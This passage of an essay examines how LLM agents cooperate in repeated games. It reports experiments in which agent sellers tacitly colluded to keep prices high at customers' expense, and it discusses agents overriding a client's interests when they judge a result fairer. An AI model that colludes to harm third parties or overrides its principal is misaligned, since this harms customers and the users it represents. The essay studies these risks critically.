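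If the rival sells *y* units, a seller who offers *x* earns *x*(15 − *x* − *y*), which is highest when *x* is (15 − *y*)/2. Both sellers are doing this when each sells 5 units, so that is the Nash equilibrium. The price is 5 and each earns 25. If each sells only 3.75 units, the price rises to 7.5 and each earns about 28.1, the most they can earn together.

Both agents reached this quantity, 3.75 units each, by the fifth round. They had begun at 5, and one cut its quantity to 4 in the second round. Yao and colleagues call the result the social optimum because they add up only the agents' payoffs. The two sellers gain 6.25 between them, but their customers' benefit, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by nearly 22, from 50 to about 28.1.

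The next table compares the two situations in a last round where the partner cooperates.

| Last-round choice | Player | Partner | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project: cooperate | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Joint project: defect | 5 | 0 | – | 5 |
| Market: sell 3.75 units | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 84.4 |
| Market: sell 5 units | 31.3 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 93.0 |

The joint project and the market are the same game for the players. If each seller can choose only 3.75 or 5 units, the four possible profits are about 23.4, 25, 28.1 and 31.3. Subtracting 23.4 and dividing by 1.56 gives the familiar payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, so the two-thirds threshold for cooperating with a cooperator applies to both. An agent that looks only at the players' payoffs and cooperates to the end in the joint project will therefore also keep prices high in the market.

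An agent that gave equal weight to everyone affected would cooperate in the project and defect in the market. But it would have to know there were customers, and the Cournot prompt that Yao and colleagues print doesn't mention any.

Defenders of cooperative dispositions can reply that the problem is collusion, and that developers should train agents to refuse it. An honest and considerate employee can still refuse to join a cartel. This is probably right, but it requires an agent to recognise a cartel when nobody has proposed one, as when the two sellers reached 3.75 units without exchanging a message.

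The experiment does not show that models will seek out such arrangements unprompted. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff moved to the Nash equilibrium. Those told only to maximise their total over several rounds changed their quantities slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Agents cooperated steadily when their prompts also pointed out the possible joint gains. Yao and colleagues print an example prompt from a related game about bidding for network capacity. It states that lower bids would help everyone and includes advice to match low bids and punish high ones.

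The sellers' restraint also faded near the end. One raised its quantity to 4.5 units in round 9, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. This fits Affonso's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in a known last round. Here, sellers who cooperated to the end would have denied customers the lower price.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, uses negotiation as an example. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party, but not to represent that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it does not have to follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial.

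Under this guidance, what an agent should do in round 10 depends partly on whether it has promised to cooperate. If it has, honesty is a reason to keep the promise. If it hasn't, giving up a client's points for the partner's benefit looks like representing the partner instead of the client, unless being considerate requires it. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic wants a Claude model acting for a client to show the last-round cooperation that Affonso found.

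Anthropic also mentions that the agent on the other side may be another instance of Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, points out that the constitution does not explicitly discuss functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning. This theory could favour cooperation between copies even when they represent different people.

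OpenAI puts more emphasis on instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wants its models to follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. By this standard, a model that gives away a user's points because it thinks the result is fairer has probably overstepped.

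There are limits here too on what users can tell a model to do. OpenAI describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override, and says that its hard rules, which users can't override at all, include avoiding behaviour that could violate laws. Such a rule would cover an explicit price-fixing agreement wherever the law forbids one, but may not cover two sellers who avoid undercutting each other without an agreement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask when these are unclear. An agent with a valuable last move could ask its user whether to defect.

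Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 make opposite choices in the last round, but comparing companies can't show whether these aims or some other part of their training made the difference. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec.

### Changing the game instead

The designers of a marketplace for agents can change the incentives so that even selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning turned off.

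In the repetition version, the same players had an 80% chance of playing another round together after each one. In the reputation version, each player met new partners and saw how those partners had played before. Some players also saw how those partners' earlier partners had played.

Mediation lets players delegate their choice to a third party that follows a plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, a player whose partner delegates gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting.

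Contracts change the payoffs by adding payments between players. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 3 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 5 − 3 = 2, while cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, cooperating now yields 0 + 3 = 3, while defecting yields 1, so cooperation is the dominant action. In the experiment, the models themselves proposed mediators or contracts and voted on them before playing.

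The table gives the average payoffs on the same scale as before, from 0 when everyone defects to 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Change to the game | Equal mix of models | After selection for higher earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
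| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection favours defection in the unchanged games but now favours cooperation. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and equilibrium play, so these results don't depend on goodwill.

Contracts and mediation are the most relevant here because they work in a single round, and therefore in a last one. Repetition requires more than one round, and Tewolde and colleagues stress that players must not know when the game will end. Repetition secured about 77% of the possible gain from cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, but only 33% in the three-player public goods game.

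Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at encouraging cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and longer records reduced cooperation further. A company that hopes agents will behave well in one-off dealings because others can look up their past should not assume that current models use such records sensibly.

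Mechanisms have their own drawbacks. Somebody has to enforce the payments or run the mediator, and some losses can't be repaid in money or points. Less capable models also did poorly, with GPT-4o averaging only 0.24 under mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate.

A generous model can lose out under contracts too. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. Claude's 0.85 average is very uncertain because they ran each combination of models only three times.

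Changing the game can also support collusion, as Tewolde and colleagues warn of their own methods. Two sellers, for example, could sign a contract that penalises whoever sells more. The people who run a market may be able to make collusion harder by hiding individual sellers' choices. When Yao and colleagues showed larger groups of agents only the total quantity, and not what each rival had chosen, the agents behaved erratically and did not settle into cooperation.

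A contract that can cover the last move is a better safeguard than a disposition to cooperate, because the partner doesn't need to know who built the agent or what its prompt says. But people can't write a contract for every favour, deadline or piece of shared information, so a partner still has to rely on how the agent tends to behave when no contract applies.

### What conditional cooperation leaves open

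A conditional cooperator seems a sensible compromise, since it can share the gains from cooperation without letting a defector exploit it for long. Models do produce such strategies, but with important differences. Pal and colleagues asked each of five models for its first move and for its next move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They asked each model every question 50 times. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers for four of the models.

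| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

GPT-4o's strategy is known as Grim because it never cooperates again after a defection. Claude Sonnet 4's, called Forgiver, defects after a partner exploits it but cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. Llama's is a version of generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates even after the partner defects. Gemini's resembles "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that didn't. GPT-5's falls between that strategy and Forgiver.

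Forgiver is easier to exploit than it looks. Against a constant defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation. The defector gets 5 and 1 points in turn, averaging 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Over ten rounds it collects 30 points and Forgiver only 5. If the game may end after any round, defecting is slightly better than cooperating, because the 5 comes before the 1. Pal and colleagues accordingly find that Forgiver is no longer an equilibrium strategy once the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round.

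Even so, Claude's strategies won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated, in which each model's strategy played the other four and a copy of itself. Nearly all of these strategies opened by cooperating, so recovering quickly from mistakes mattered more than protecting against determined defectors. A developer's choice between Grim and Forgiver should depend on the partners its agents are likely to meet.

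Choosing between these strategies doesn't settle what to do in the last round. All of them cooperate after mutual cooperation, however many rounds remain, so after nine cooperative rounds they all cooperate in round 10.

A developer could add an exception for a known last round. This would gain the user a point or two per partner, but partners who knew about the exception would have a reason to defect earlier. Without it, the agent remains predictable to the end and the user forgoes those points.

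A more attractive rule is to keep any promise to cooperate, including in the last round, and otherwise do what serves the user. This fits Anthropic's stated aims on honesty and loyalty, and a partner who wants last-round cooperation can ask the agent to promise it. But the partner has little reason to rely on that promise if the user can secretly tell the agent to break it, so developers would have to decide whether to allow such instructions.

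Conditional cooperation also does not protect people outside the game. When Yao and colleagues made one seller raise its quantity to 5.625 units, the other raised its own from 3.75 to 5, then returned to 3.75 when the first seller cut back to 2.5. This kind of response would protect an agent from exploitation in a joint project, but in a market it punishes the seller whose extra output lowers the price, which is how a cartel keeps its members from overproducing. An agent that retaliates and forgives in this way would still need a separate rule against helping to keep prices high.
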